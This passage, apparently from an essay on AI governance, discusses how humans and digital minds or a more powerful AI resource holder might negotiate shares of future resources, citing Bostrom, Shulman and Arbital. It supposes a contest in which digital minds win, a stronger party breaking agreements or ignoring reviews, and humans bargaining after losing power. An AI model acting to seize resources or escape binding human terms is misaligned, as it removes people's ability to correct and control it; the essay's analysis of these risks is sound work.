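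People could combine these procedures, since each serves a different purpose. An assembly could propose a human position, a referendum could approve it, and a tribunal could weigh it against the claims of digital minds while the reserve kept everyone safe. But a manipulated assembly would put a flawed proposal before the voters, and a treaty bot could then make the mistake permanent.

It is also hard to bind a more powerful resource holder to terms that humans can later revise. The resource holder would have little reason to sign if humans could change the terms whenever they liked, but if neither side could change them, humans would have to live with any error. A treaty could let both sides reopen certain questions, such as the number of people alive, at fixed intervals and leave the other terms unchanged.

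### Agreeing before anyone knows who will hold power

People often accept fair terms more readily when they don't know which side they will be on. Bostrom and Shulman apply this idea to disputes about facts, arguing that rival groups that each think they are right have reason to support accurate AI systems before they learn who is wrong. Arbital makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's proposal, which people can accept more easily before the AI gives them an answer they dislike.

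The same reasoning applies to shares of resources. Compare Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which gives humans 0.01%, with a contest in which one side takes everything. Let *q* be the chance that digital minds would win the contest. Someone who cares only about humans values the compromise at 0.9, on Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, and the contest at 1 − *q*. A total utilitarian values the compromise at 0.9999 and the contest at *q*. Both prefer the compromise if

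0.1 < *q* < 0.9999

More generally, if humans receive a share *h*, the total utilitarian prefers the deal only if *q* is below 1 − *h*. With a share of 10%, *q* must be below 90%. If humans ask for more, the other side will lose interest in a deal at a lower confidence of winning. The lower limit depends on the estimate of 90%, but even if the compromise were valued at 0.5, both sides would gain over a wide range.

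A winner could still do slightly better by breaking the agreement afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both sides do well than to stop one from trampling the other later. They also ask whether terms that looked attractive beforehand would be morally permissible to enforce. Their test is whether we would accept the same terms for non-digital minds in a similar position. Rules on copied voters might pass, since we would want them if humans could copy themselves, but a rule that left digital minds in misery would fail.

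The digital minds with the largest claims may not exist in time to sign the agreement. The parties would be people who mainly care about humans, people who also care about possible future minds, and the governments and companies that might control the first very capable AI systems. Arbital suggests that people could agree now on what the builders of a later AI should do, and set up checks to hold those builders to it. Trustees could speak for the absent digital minds, although humans would appoint every trustee.

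Humanity has strong reasons not to fix the figure itself too soon. In an Arbital thought experiment, the ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence what to do and ask for glorious deaths in battle. People today might make a mistake that looks just as strange to their descendants. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific, permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove people's wish to reverse them. They would rather secure an opportunity for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on what people conclude.

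Waiting is also risky because humans might have to negotiate the figure after losing most of their power. They could reduce this risk by agreeing early on the reserve, who takes part and how to settle disputes, and leaving the final share until later. Both sides could also agree not to use certain resources in the meantime. Bostrom and Shulman note that total utilitarians care about how much good there is, not where or when it happens, so they might accept influence over distant galaxies in the far future and leave nearer resources alone. But a resource holder in a hurry to expand would want the nearest resources first.

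Another option would be a provisional figure with a date for review. Humans would still have something if the later talks failed, and digital minds would not be bound permanently by a mistake in humans' favour. But the review would mean little if the stronger party could refuse to hold it or ignore the new figure. Humans would have to secure a guaranteed review and a binding result in the original agreement, while they still had something to bargain with.
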